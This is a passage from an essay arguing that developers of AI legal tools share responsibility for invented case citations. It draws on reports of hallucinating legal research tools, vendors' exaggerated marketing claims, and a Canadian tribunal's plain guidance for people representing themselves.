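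The case for holding developers responsible starts with who uses their tools. Most of the American filers in Charlotin's database had no lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), thinks it unsurprising that people who can't afford a lawyer turn to cheap AI tools, and calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them". Telling these people to verify a case doesn't help if they don't know where to look. Using a chatbot also makes warnings less effective, because, Axios argues, the basic experience encourages people to assume a polished answer is correct.

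Research tools built for lawyers also invent sources. Mondaq reports that a Canadian immigration lawyer relied on Visto.ai, a research tool made for his field, and it invented legal authorities. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that search real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared legal software companies' advertising over time and concluded that most had made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and then backtracked, at least implicitly.

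Developers can also fix a fault once for all users, who would otherwise have to catch it in every draft. If Charlotin is right that better tools explain most of the recent decline, developers have reduced false citations more in one year than judges did in three years.

The user's duty to check is strongest where checking is easy and the user has help. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and Busch's staff could have asked Pahnke. The duty is much weaker for a tenant fighting an eviction alone with a free chatbot. A rule like the one at Canada's Social Security Tribunal is more useful to her than a fine. The tribunal tells people in plain language to search for the case in a legal database, and warns that if they can't find it, it may not exist.
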